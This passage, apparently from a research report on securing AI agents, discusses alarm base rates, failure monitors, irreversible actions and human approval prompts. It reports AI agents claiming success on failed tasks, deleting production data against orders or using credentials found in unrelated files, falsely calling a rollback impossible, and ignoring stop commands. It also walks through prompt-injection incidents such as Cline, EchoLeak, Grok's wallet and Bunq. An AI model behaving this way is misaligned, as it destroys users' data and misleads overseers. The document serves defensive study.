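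In 2000, Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* applied this reasoning to computer break-ins. His example is a small office whose computers record 100,000 events a day, two of which are attacks. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, staff would get about 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of alarms would be real even if the detector caught both attacks. For two thirds of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to one in 100,000. Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff cope with false alarms, but studies of industrial control rooms suggested that most operators lose faith in a system well before half its alarms are false.

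Catching more attacks would barely raise the share of alarms that are real. If the monitor in the million-call example caught every attack, one alarm in 401 would be real instead of one in 425. Cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth of its current level would raise the share to about one in 43.

False alarms also affect the timing condition, because they delay the response. At two minutes each, 4,000 alarms take about 133 hours to review. If they all came from one day's calls, one employee reviewing them in order might take more than three weeks to reach the supplier's payment, and a one-day hold would have expired by then.

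*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes how acting on every signal from a conventional detector is expensive, while ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It proposes policies that set a waiting time before acting. Waiting may bring more evidence, but it also uses up response time, so it suits a payment on hold much better than an instant one.

Another remedy is to monitor a smaller group of calls in which attacks are more common. If all ten malicious calls are among 10,000 payments, the same error rates give about 40 false alarms and nine real ones, so nearly one alarm in five is real. This assumes the monitor is as accurate on payments as on other calls, which the company would have to test. Monitoring only payments would also miss attacks that use other tools.

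### Agents' reports of their own work

The simplest form of monitoring is to read the agent's closing message. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) tested how far an operator can trust that message. They ran an agent on 361 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer work such as editing spreadsheets and changing settings. The agent's average score was 82.9, above the human reference of 72.4, but it did not fully complete 71 of the tasks.

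Of those 71 failed runs, 64 ended with a claim of success, and 61 of these claims mentioned no obstacle. Six other runs used up their permitted steps, and a content filter stopped the last one. The agent could have declared failure at any point but never did in about 9,100 calls. Kumar and colleagues found no evidence of deliberate deception. The agent often recorded difficulties in its intermediate reasoning. In one failed browser task it wrote, "Wait, I've been going in circles", and later reported the task as done.

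CURA is an external alarm that ignores the closing message and follows the run itself. At each step it combines six signals, including phrases such as "not working" in the agent's reasoning, the amount of text the agent produces, and how far the next screen differs from what successful runs would lead it to expect. The result is a suspicion score *S*, which CURA adds to a running total *W*:

*W*ₜ = max(0, *W*ₜ₋₁ + *S*ₜ − 0.5)

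The total climbs during a series of suspicious steps and falls back towards zero when the run looks normal again. CURA raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. Kumar and colleagues set the threshold using only successful runs, so that the false-alarm rate stays below a chosen limit with 95% confidence.

| Limit on false alarms | Measured false-alarm rate | Failures caught | Median warning before the run ended |
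|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% | 28.2% | 42 steps |
| 10% | 6.6% | 42.3% | 31 steps |
| 20% | 15.9% | 60.6% | 19 steps |

At the 10% limit, CURA caught about 30 failures and raised about 19 false alarms, so roughly 60% of its alarms were real. Its false-alarm rate is about sixteen times that of the monitor in the million-call example, but its alarms are far more likely to be real because a fifth of these runs failed, while only one call in 100,000 in that example was malicious.

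The alarms also came early enough to be useful. Kumar and colleagues repeated 70 of the failed tasks and let a stronger model step in when the alarm sounded, this time at the 20% limit. It stepped in on 38 tasks, and 23 of the 70 succeeded, the same number as when the stronger model was the planner for all 70. Some of these tasks might have succeeded on a second try anyway. Stopping the agent at the alarm was less attractive because it cut the share of tasks fully completed from 80.3% to 72.3%.

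CURA is much less promising against prompt injection. It caught 61% of failures in tasks that involved several programs, but only 22% in browser tasks and none in media player or document tasks. The failures it missed were mostly quick and showed no sign of struggle, and a diverted payment would probably look the same. Kumar and colleagues do not claim that CURA works against an agent trying to evade it. A warning 31 steps before the end of a run may also come after the harm, since an agent can send a payment early and then carry on with other work.

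The result about closing messages applies more widely. An assistant that had paid the thief could accurately report that it had paid the invoice.

### What monitoring does well

Monitoring can help before any harm occurs if the attacker needs several tries. David C expects that attackers will need to refine their attacks, and suggests watching for failed calls as an early sign. Suppose a fixed rule refuses three payments to unfamiliar accounts in one week, each after an email in the paper supplier's name. The rule prevents the losses, but someone has to read the log to find out that the company is a target. That person can then warn the supplier or block the sender before a fourth attempt.

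Counting refusals can also limit repeated attempts. According to Anthropic, auto mode ends the process when an agent reaches the refusal limit and no user is present to take over. If each attempt had an independent 5.7% chance of passing the check, an agent that made twenty attempts would have a 69% chance of getting at least one through. Stopping after three refusals in a row, as auto mode does, would reduce that chance to 16%. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, so these figures only illustrate why a limit helps.

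After a successful attack, the company has to find out what happened. In *DriftNet*, Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) trained a small model to label each step in a record of an agent's work. The labels mark harmless steps, the step where planted text entered, the steps that served the attacker, and planted text that the agent resisted. In the invoice example, the labels would identify the email that contained the planted text and the changes and payments to investigate. The model also receives a list of the user's contacts, because sending a document to a colleague and sending it to a stranger can otherwise look alike.

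On a test set of synthetic records, DriftNet found the exact entry point in 98.7% of the attacked runs. It raised no alarm on any of the 218 runs in which the agent resisted the attack, and flagged 2.9% of harmless runs that looked suspicious. Real logs will probably be harder. One generator produced all the records, and Pinjari and Saint-Germain report that a simple lookup of names and addresses could tell attacked from harmless runs with 86% accuracy, so the data contain an artificial clue. The runs were also only three to eleven steps long.

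The company can't trace an attack from the record of one run if the planted text has been in the agent's memory for weeks. It needs logs that go back to when the text was stored and that record which document led to each stored memory. Chu warns that such an attack may show no detectable anomaly, either when the text enters the memory or when it takes effect.

Records of past incidents can also improve the other layers. Anthropic built its test set of 52 real overreaching actions from sessions in which an employee had refused an action or someone had flagged it afterwards. Its reviewing model missed a much larger share of these actions than of the synthetic cases, which would have been the only cases available for measuring misses without those records.

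## Which actions cannot be undone?

A late alarm leads to lasting damage only when nobody can reverse what the agent has done. If the office assistant spoils a spreadsheet on Friday night, an employee can open Friday's saved version on Monday and lose a few minutes. But nobody can take back a customer list that the assistant has emailed to a stranger, so noticing within a minute is hardly better than noticing on Monday.

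### Restoration, compensation and permanent loss

People can undo an action if the earlier state still exists somewhere and is easy enough to restore. Edits under version control are the standard example.

Payments are harder to reverse. A bank may be able to recall one, but once a thief has moved the money on, the company can only hope to get the same amount from somewhere else, such as an insurer. This compensation leaves the company about as well off as before, but it doesn't reverse the payment.

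In May 2026, an attacker used prompt injection to make xAI's model Grok and a connected payment agent give away 3 billion crypto tokens. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) puts their value at $150,000 to $200,000. No bank can reverse such a transfer, so recovery depends largely on whoever now holds the tokens. According to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, the founder of the wallet service Bankr said that about 80% of the funds had come back and the rest were in dispute.

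Compensation may also be owed to someone who never used the agent. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that removed another member from a waiting list while exploring a booking system. When its user asked it to undo this, the agent reported that it couldn't restore the member's place. The organiser could offer a place on another day, but that might not make up for the lost one.

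Some losses can be neither undone nor made good with money. Google's coding agent Antigravity was clearing one project's temporary files when it deleted a whole section of the user's drive. The command it used bypasses the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the data largely failed. Physical injury is another example, because court-awarded damages rarely leave the injured person as well off as before. Whether money can make up for a loss is partly a matter of judgement, since some people would accept money for a deleted file and others wouldn't.

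A harm's permanence and its size are separate questions, but people often rate them together. When Anthropic had a model grade flagged Claude Code sessions for severity, the scale ran from 0, for a fully reversible act such as overwriting a scratch file, to 10, for company-wide, irreversible harm such as leaking all of a company's source code. Deleting rows from a production database, the one a business runs on, counted as 7. A single scale is convenient for ranking incidents, but a score of 7 doesn't show whether a deletion can be reversed from a backup in an hour or can't be reversed at all.

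### Disclosure

A leak is the clearest case of permanent loss. The company still has the file, but it no longer has exclusive access to the contents, and no backup can restore that. It also can't count the copies or confirm that a stranger who promises to delete one has done so.

A leaked password is no longer secret, but a thief may not use it until days later, so changing it before then can still prevent the misuse. Changing it doesn't recall anything the thief has already copied with it. For a medical record, the only time to prevent the harm is before the leak, because the patient can't change the facts in it.

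Published material is also hard to withdraw. Wang and colleagues cite Microsoft's Copilot, which kept returning stored content from more than 20,000 code repositories after their owners had made them private or deleted them. The owners could replace the exposed keys and access tokens, but they could not make the code secret again.

#### Cline, 2025–26: an attack

Cline, which makes an AI coding tool, set up an agent to sort bug reports that anyone could file. Planted text in a report could make the agent run commands, and from there an attacker could reach the credentials that Cline used to publish its software. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) gives the dates:

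- **21 December 2025:** Cline puts the agent into service.
- **1 January 2026:** The security researcher Adnan Khan reports the flaw privately. Cline doesn't act on the report.
- **9 February:** Khan makes the flaw public. Within 30 minutes, Cline removes the agent and starts replacing its credentials. For npm, a public registry of software packages, it deletes the wrong token, and the exposed one stays valid.
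- **17 February, 3:26 a.m. Pacific time:** Someone uses that token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool.
- **17 February, 11:23 a.m.:** By now Cline has published a corrected version and revoked the token.

Cline therefore had 39 days of private warning, then eight more days in which correctly replacing the exposed token would have prevented the misuse. Its staff checked their work on 9 February. The registry's management page showed no active tokens, but that page didn't list the exposed one.

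The unauthorised version installed the open-source program OpenClaw and was otherwise identical to the previous release. Cline could withdraw the release, but users had to remove OpenClaw from their machines. Cline found no malicious code and no theft of user data, so nearly all of the harm was reversible. This was due to the attacker's choice rather than any defence. Eight hours would have been enough for a malicious version to copy secrets from the computers that installed it. Cline also had to audit every release since December across four distribution channels to rule out other tampering.

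#### EchoLeak, 2025: a flaw found by researchers

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Outlook and other office programs, extract sensitive data without the user clicking anything. Aim named the flaw EchoLeak and reported it to Microsoft. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports that Microsoft first tried to fix it in April and found further problems in May. Aim waited for a complete fix before publishing on 11 June.

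Microsoft said that the flaw had not affected customers, and SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* cites its statement that nobody had exploited it outside research, so there was nothing to recover. But for about five months, customers' safety depended partly on nobody else finding the flaw. If a thief had found it in February, the final fix would have stopped further leaks but would not have recovered any documents already stolen. The victim might not have known to investigate, since Copilot would have hidden where its instructions came from.

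### The same command in different circumstances

Nobody can tell from a command alone whether its effect can be undone. Anthropic describes an internal case in which a report failed to upload to a company drive and Claude Code tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the second attempt, which differed from the first in its destination but not in its content or purpose.

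Whether a reset can be undone also depends on the circumstances. A reset returns a project's files to their last saved version, so it changes nothing if there is no unsaved work. But if a developer has worked all day without saving a version, it can erase the day's work, and version control can't restore that work because it never recorded it. This is why auto mode checks destinations and unsaved work.

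#### PocketOS, 2026: an accident

PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses, lost its production database on 24 April 2026. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane, covers the first 30 hours. Cursor, a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its credentials. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The volume held the production database and its backups. The deletion took nine seconds, too little time for anyone to respond.

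Crane alerted Railway's managers within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, they still couldn't say whether recovery was possible. Meanwhile, PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. The rental businesses had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars on Saturday morning, so Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written by Abdelwahab for Railway, reports that the company later recovered the database, and Tom's Hardware describes the restoration as apparently complete. Railway keeps separate offsite copies in case of disaster. Its control panel had made PocketOS's ordinary backups look unavailable, which probably added to the impression that everything was gone. Recovering the data could not undo the disruption to PocketOS's customers that Saturday or restore the working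 days the company had lost.

Whether a deletion on Railway could be undone depended on how it was requested. A person who deleted a volume through the dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but the programming interface that the agent used deleted it immediately. (Railway has since added the delay there too.) Eleven days before the PocketOS accident, another customer had deleted the wrong volume through the same interface. In *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) asked whether any copy survived, and a Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. Neither of them mentioned the disaster copies. Railway may have looked harder for PocketOS's data because Crane's post had attracted wide attention, though neither side says so.

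The offsite copies did not help a third customer. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad wrote that a command run inside the database had deleted bookings, customer data and financial records, and asked for the same recovery that PocketOS had received. According to a reply on Railway's forum, its safeguards covered the deletion of a volume. In this case, only the volume's contents had been deleted. The customer had to try to rebuild the data from the database's own files and log of changes.

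#### Replit, 2025: another accident

In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted company founder Jason Lemkin's production database, even though he had ordered a freeze on all changes. Lemkin learned of the deletion only after it was complete, and the agent then told him that a rollback was impossible. In a post of 18 July reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that "the rollback did work", while Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data by hand. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced automatic separation of test and production databases and better rollback.

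An agent's opinion of whether an action is reversible is therefore poor evidence either way. Replit's agent said data was lost when it had survived. The agent at PocketOS wrote afterwards that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment, although an explanation written after the event is weak evidence of why the agent acted. Someone who believes a false report of permanent loss may do further damage, for instance by building a new database over files that an expert could have recovered.

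### Harmless steps that add up

An action can also become irreversible because of something the agent did earlier. On Monday, the office assistant might delete old backups to free space, which does no harm while the live database is intact. On Thursday, it might rebuild the live database, which is normally safe because a backup exists. A reviewer who considered either step alone could reasonably approve it, but if the rebuild fails, the company has nothing to restore from.

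Disclosure can happen the same way. The assistant saves a customer list in a project folder and a week later shares the folder with a supplier who needs an order form. The supplier can now see the customer list, though neither action alone would have exposed it.

Sometimes an agent repeats the same kind of action, and only the total does harm. Wang and colleagues give the example of an agent based on Claude that ran an office vending business for three weeks. Customers repeatedly persuaded it to lower prices and give away goods, until the business went broke. No single discount would have ruined it, so a limit on the total would have helped more than a limit on each transaction.

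Attackers can exploit this too. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) describes how prompt injection has grown from single manipulations into multi-stage attacks. At Cline, the agent that sorted bug reports had no permission to change the company's code, and its permissions would have looked modest to anyone who reviewed them separately from the release process.

A check on whether a step is reversible needs a record of what the agent has already deleted, shared or spent. Reversibility may also depend on what other agents and employees have done in the meantime, which the agent's own record doesn't include.

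### No time to intervene, no means of repair

Wang and colleagues name two ways people fail to limit the harm. They sorted 695 incidents from two public databases of AI failures into twelve types, with some incidents belonging to several. Most involved neither prompt injection nor an attacker.

"No timely intervention" covers 60 incidents in which people could see the failure but had no meaningful chance to stop it before it took effect. In 54 of them, the agent was working with high autonomy, meaning it took the lead and people only delegated, approved or observed. In one incident, someone induced an agent at a financial services firm to export 45,000 customer records. The export required no approval, and the system logged it only after the data had left.

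"No effective repair" covers 42 incidents in which the people affected could not undo the action, correct the outcome or get a meaningful remedy. These were split nearly evenly between low and high autonomy, with 20 at high autonomy. At low autonomy, the problem was usually a statement that kept reappearing. For example, Copilot falsely described a German journalist as having committed the crimes he had reported on, and the correction lasted three days. At high autonomy, people had to undo something the agent had done, which was possible only if the action had left intact the material needed to reverse it.

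A lack of timely intervention and a loss of the means of reversal can occur separately. Wang and colleagues rightly list PocketOS as an example of "no timely intervention", but they also use its deleted backups to illustrate lost means of reversal without mentioning that Railway restored the data. In another case, the user had time to intervene but still couldn't limit the loss. An alignment director at Meta watched an agent delete her email and repeatedly told it to stop, but it continued until she reached her computer and ended the process. By then, more than 200 emails were permanently gone. Wang and colleagues class this as a failure of the intervention itself.

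As Wang and colleagues warn, these counts show what journalists and others reported, not how often agents fail. Incidents that someone quietly fixed the same day are probably rare in such databases, so the share of failures that cause lasting harm may well be lower than the databases suggest.

### Decisions made on manipulated advice

An agent can contribute to irreversible harm without taking any action that a check could block. In David C's example, a hidden instruction in a CV leads the model to write a favourable assessment, and a person then hires the candidate. When someone finds the hidden line months later, the company can dismiss the new employee, at some cost, but the better candidates may have taken other jobs.

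The output here shows little sign of manipulation, because a favourable assessment is the kind of output the recruiter asked for. A reviewing model could detect the manipulation only by comparing the assessment with the CV, which would expose it to the planted text too.

Businesses already try to influence advice in this way. Microsoft's *That helpful “Summarize with AI” button?* reports more than 50 different hidden prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, meant to make an assistant remember a company as a trusted source or recommend it first. These figures don't measure how many purchases the prompts changed. Since the prompts target the assistant's memory, one success could affect advice for months. Deleting the false memory corrects later advice but doesn't undo a contract the user may already have signed.

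In medicine, the resulting harm can be physical. Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, simulated 216 conversations between patients and commercial models. Injected text led to unsafe recommendations in 94.4% of trials, and in 91.7% of the scenarios with the most serious potential harm. Those scenarios involved drugs such as thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects if taken during pregnancy. Correcting the advice after a patient has taken the drug would not reverse its effects. The study involved no real patients, and models have since become much harder to manipulate, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems.

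A payment or a leak can also start with an assistant's advice. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe a flaw they found while testing the online bank's assistant. Planted text could make it show a user a false request to confirm their identity. The request would appear inside the bank's own app and could mention the user's real transactions, which would make it far more convincing than an ordinary fraudulent email. Bunq's filters didn't prevent this, but the bank has since fixed the flaw. Vissers and Van hamme work for Blue41, which sells protection for such assistants, so they have an interest in the problem. Even so, the case is a good reason not to assume that an assistant is safe because it can only read and answer.

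The paper supplier's email could succeed in the same way. Suppose the company stops the assistant from making payments, so it only summarises the email, but it adds that the supplier has confirmed the new account. An employee reads the summary and makes the transfer by hand. The assistant's log then contains no payment for a monitor to flag, and the bank's records show an intentional transfer by an authorised employee.

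## How well do people catch a dangerous action when asked to approve it?

If the assistant can make payments itself, the company can require an employee to approve each one. The approval prompt comes before the money moves, so a refusal prevents the loss.

The person also knows what they wanted, which a reviewing model has to infer. A user who wrote "Clean up the PR" knows whether they meant that to cover overwriting a project's history. An employee who doubts the paper supplier's new account number can also phone the supplier.

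*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) makes a legal case for confirmation prompts on similar grounds. Some agents email outsiders, make payments or change live databases. If the permanence of these actions leaves an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the paper argues that reviewing them afterwards is not enough, and that the safeguards should include a confirmation prompt before high-impact actions.

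All of this assumes that the person reads the prompt and recognises the danger.

### How people treat the prompts

By mid-2026, Claude Code users were approving 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic. When the agent presented a whole plan instead, users rejected 39% of the plans.

The 97% figure alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because most of the commands were probably harmless, so an attentive user would have approved them too. The contrast with plans is stronger evidence, but people may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach. Users' settings are clearer evidence. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point turned off the prompts or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off.

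Approval fatigue is the decline in attention when people must approve many actions, nearly all of them harmless. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only three said they read prompts carefully. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. A product that turns repeated approvals into a standing permission may therefore grant one that the user never deliberately chose to give.

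*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to the damage in 105 of them. In 80 reports, the agent acted without asking for approval because of the user's settings. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Some reports involved both. A prompt to run a script, for example, may show only the script's name, so the user approves whatever code is inside.

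### An experiment with 1,053 testers

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment that measured how often people stop a dangerous command. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one ordinary approval prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command did not run even if the tester approved it. Anthropic also tested auto mode on the same commands.

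| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands and auto mode stopped 89%. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, which brought the number stopped by at least one of the two to 943. At their overall rate, they would have refused about 16 of those 116. The commands that auto mode missed therefore seem to have been harder for people as well.

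Auto mode didn't get its result by blocking everything, since it rarely blocks harmless calls in real use.

The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this decline, although testers with long sessions may have differed from the others. Shorter shifts or more breaks would leave most of the problem in place, because testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

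The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose from a bad command. A developer whose own database is at risk may well read more carefully. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were clearly dangerous, whereas real attackers would try to make theirs look ordinary.

Each tester saw only one planted command, so the experiment can't show whether a few people are reliably careful or everyone is careful about one time in seven. The difference matters to a company choosing who should approve payments, because if some employees catch nearly everything, it can give them the job.

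The experiment also compares auto mode with typical reviewers, not careful ones. The result is strong evidence that routine approval, such as a tester clicking through a coding session, is a weak defence. It doesn't show how well a more careful reviewer would do, such as an accountant who approves six large payments a day and checks each against a supplier's record.

### Evidence from real sessions

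Anthropic also examined real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts whose owners had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded the severity of each action and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Among the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained serious harm (at least as bad as deleting production data) that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. The gap persisted at every severity level Anthropic tested.

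These were real projects with real stakes, which the experiment lacked. But the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they also depend on how often the safety systems flag sessions without serious harm. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions and six cases of serious harm, all flagged. If the systems flagged 95 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the modes were equally safe. Anthropic's published figures don't rule this out.

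Users also chose their own mode. Those who chose auto mode may have had more experience or safer projects, which would make auto mode look better than it is, or they may have given the agent longer and riskier tasks, which would make it look worse. A model judged whether the user had asked for each action, but misreading consent was the most common fault Anthropic found in its own reviewing model.

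Anthropic has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, and it reports that auto mode users on its business plans ship about 25% more pull requests. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. That recommendation is compatible with the experiment if such reviews are rare and reviewers take their time, although Anthropic's data don't show how much a careful review would catch.

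### Noticing that something is wrong

After a successful prompt injection, the agent may give the user a misleading account of its work. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied how often people notice. Each of the 303 participants did three realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or answering email, with agents the researchers had already compromised. The participants didn't know the study was about security.

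When given only a general warning at the start, 8.6% of people noticed anything unusual. A reminder beside every answer raised this to 20%, and an alert that interrupted the work when the agent's output was suspicious raised it to 25%.

The alerts helped most when the output was easy to check. The share of people who noticed rose from 6.3% to 40% in a cover letter task and from 9.8% to 50% in a web search task. Checking took more work in the travel and email tasks, where the share rose only from 7.9% to 15% and from 9.3% to 15%. An invoice with new bank details is probably also hard to check, because nothing on the screen can confirm the account.

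Technical expertise didn't seem to help. With only the general warning, 6.8% of technical professionals noticed something, compared with 9.6% of other participants. The difference may be due to chance, but it gives a company little reason to expect its IT staff to catch what others miss. Some participants who missed the attack said the security alerts had increased their trust in the system.

People are also poor at noticing planted text. In *The Obvious Invisible Threat* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), 39 participants did web tasks without an agent. Each participant had one task with a pop-up privacy policy, which contained planted text justifying the collection of data the task didn't need. Thirty-eight participants accepted the policy, and 35 then entered the data. The six agents in the study fell for the same kind of attack in 18% to 74% of cases, so people did worse than any of the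 agents, although the criterion for agents was slightly different.

Many participants also fell for simpler tricks. In 29 of 39 cases, they typed sensitive information into a form field that had no place in the task. They had been told to protect this information, but it belonged to invented identities, so they may have cared less about it than about their own. Chen and colleagues did not test people supervising an agent, so the study is only indirect evidence about approval. But it suggests that an approval prompt won't work if the user has to find one bad line in a long document.

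Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, got a more encouraging result. They tested 22 participants on websites with manipulative designs, such as boxes ticked in advance and confusingly worded questions. Each participant did half the tasks alone and, for the other half, watched recordings of OpenAI's agent Operator, which they could pause or stop. Participants avoided the manipulation more often when supervising than when working alone on ten of the sixteen designs, less often on two and equally often on four. With boxes ticked in advance, for example, they avoided it 80% of the time when supervising and 33% of the time when working alone. Only about eleven people tried each design each way, so the figures for each design are rough.

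Supervisors often stopped a task because the agent had done something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions, without recognising the manipulation. They also tended to look only at what the agent was looking at. One participant said of the products the agent had passed over, "I did not even see other ones." But when the system asked them to confirm something, such as an order, they almost always examined it first. Each person supervised only eight short tasks, so they saw few of these requests and might not stay as careful over a long working day.

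### How more prompts can reduce safety

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, argues that asking a person to approve more actions does not catch more of the dangerous ones once that person gets tired, because a prompt about a harmless action uses attention the reviewer may need for a later, dangerous one.

Turan models a reviewer whose chance of catching a dangerous action at the *n*th review is

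*r*(*n*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*)),

where *C* is the reviewer's capacity, the number of reviews they can do before their attention declines. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews, half of them at the 50th, and a fifth from the 65th onwards.

Turan applied this model to 125 actions by coding agents, many of them chosen to be hard to judge. Fixed rules scored the risk of the clear actions, and a language model scored the less obvious ones. Actions above a threshold went to the simulated reviewer, and the rest ran without review. Dangerous actions ran unreviewed when the threshold was high, and the reviewer got tired and approved them when it was low. The fewest dangerous actions got through when the system asked about some of the actions but not all.

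| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through when asking about all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

This is a simulation, and Turan says the result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, which nobody has fitted to real reviewers. The exact percentages mean little for ordinary work, because about two thirds of the simulated actions counted as dangerous. The model also overstates the accuracy of fresh reviewers, because it assumes they start out perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers began at about 17%.

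Anthropic's figures allow a rough test of the same idea. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, one of which is dangerous and equally likely to come at any point, and that people catch 17% of dangerous actions in the first 50 prompts and 5% after that. If people were asked about every action, they would catch the dangerous one 11% of the time, the average of the two rates. If a filter instead picked 50 actions to ask about and let the rest run, people would catch the dangerous one 17% of the time when it was among those picked. The filter therefore helps as long as it lets through fewer than about 35% of dangerous actions, since 65% of 17% is about 11%.

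On these assumptions, the capacity argument holds if the filter is reasonably good, but a poor filter makes things worse. Even a perfect filter would only raise the catch rate from 11% to 17%, because most misses aren't due to fatigue. To do much better, people need prompts that are easier to judge.

Turan's simulation also suggests that attackers could exploit a tired reviewer, which is another reason not to spend prompts on routine actions.

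### Fewer prompts

The best direct evidence for showing people fewer prompts is the decline from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment. But *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found in a shorter test that cutting the number of prompts didn't improve people's decisions.

Yan had 113 people without a software background supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action and blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones. A second group saw ten prompts, because a model had automatically allowed the other eight actions. All seven overreaching actions were among those ten, but the group blocked 53.9% of the seven.

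Participants in a third group wrote their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, setting each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never". They saw about eleven prompts on average and blocked only about 40% of the overreaching actions. They chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, which left most decisions until a prompt appeared, and then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about.

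Eighteen prompts are probably too few to cause much fatigue, so these results don't conflict with Anthropic's. Some of the approvals may also have been sensible. In the group that saw every prompt, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, an unrequested call that few people would mind. Only 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling, and 35% let it permanently delete an old timesheet.

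A company can also reduce approval prompts by narrowing standing permissions. *Options, Not Clicks* tested ConLeash, a system in which "Always Allow" covers only actions within a specific boundary, whereas it ordinarily covers every use of the tool. For the office assistant, an employee could permanently allow payments up to a certain amount to the paper supplier's confirmed account. Routine invoices would then need no prompt, but a new account number would always trigger one.

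The timing of prompts matters too. *When Should Users Check?* (2026) tested confirmations at intervals through a task, placed to minimise the time people lose to an agent's mistakes. The 48 participants finished tasks 13.5% faster than with a single confirmation at the end, and 81% preferred the spaced confirmations. Because the method aims to save time, a payment would still need its own prompt wherever it came in the task.

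### Exact amounts and destinations

An approval prompt can only help if it shows the information a person needs to judge the action. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in deployed products show only a raw command on a single line.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of giving reviewers more information. In one scenario, a user lets an agent send an auditor "summary totals only". A planted instruction leads the agent to copy individual invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems harmless unless the reviewer knows where the file's contents came from.

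Eighty volunteers each judged twelve requests, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
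| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in words | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The drop in unsafe approvals from 55.0% to 24.2% is too large to plausibly be due to chance, but the effect of each change to the prompt is less certain. With only 20 people per group, the improvement from adding exact details could be partly luck. Hossain and colleagues estimate that the last change had an effect somewhere between a 20 percentage point decrease in unsafe approvals and a 4 point increase. The fullest prompt also did no better than the previous design on violations that depended on several earlier steps, as people approved 7 of 30 with each.

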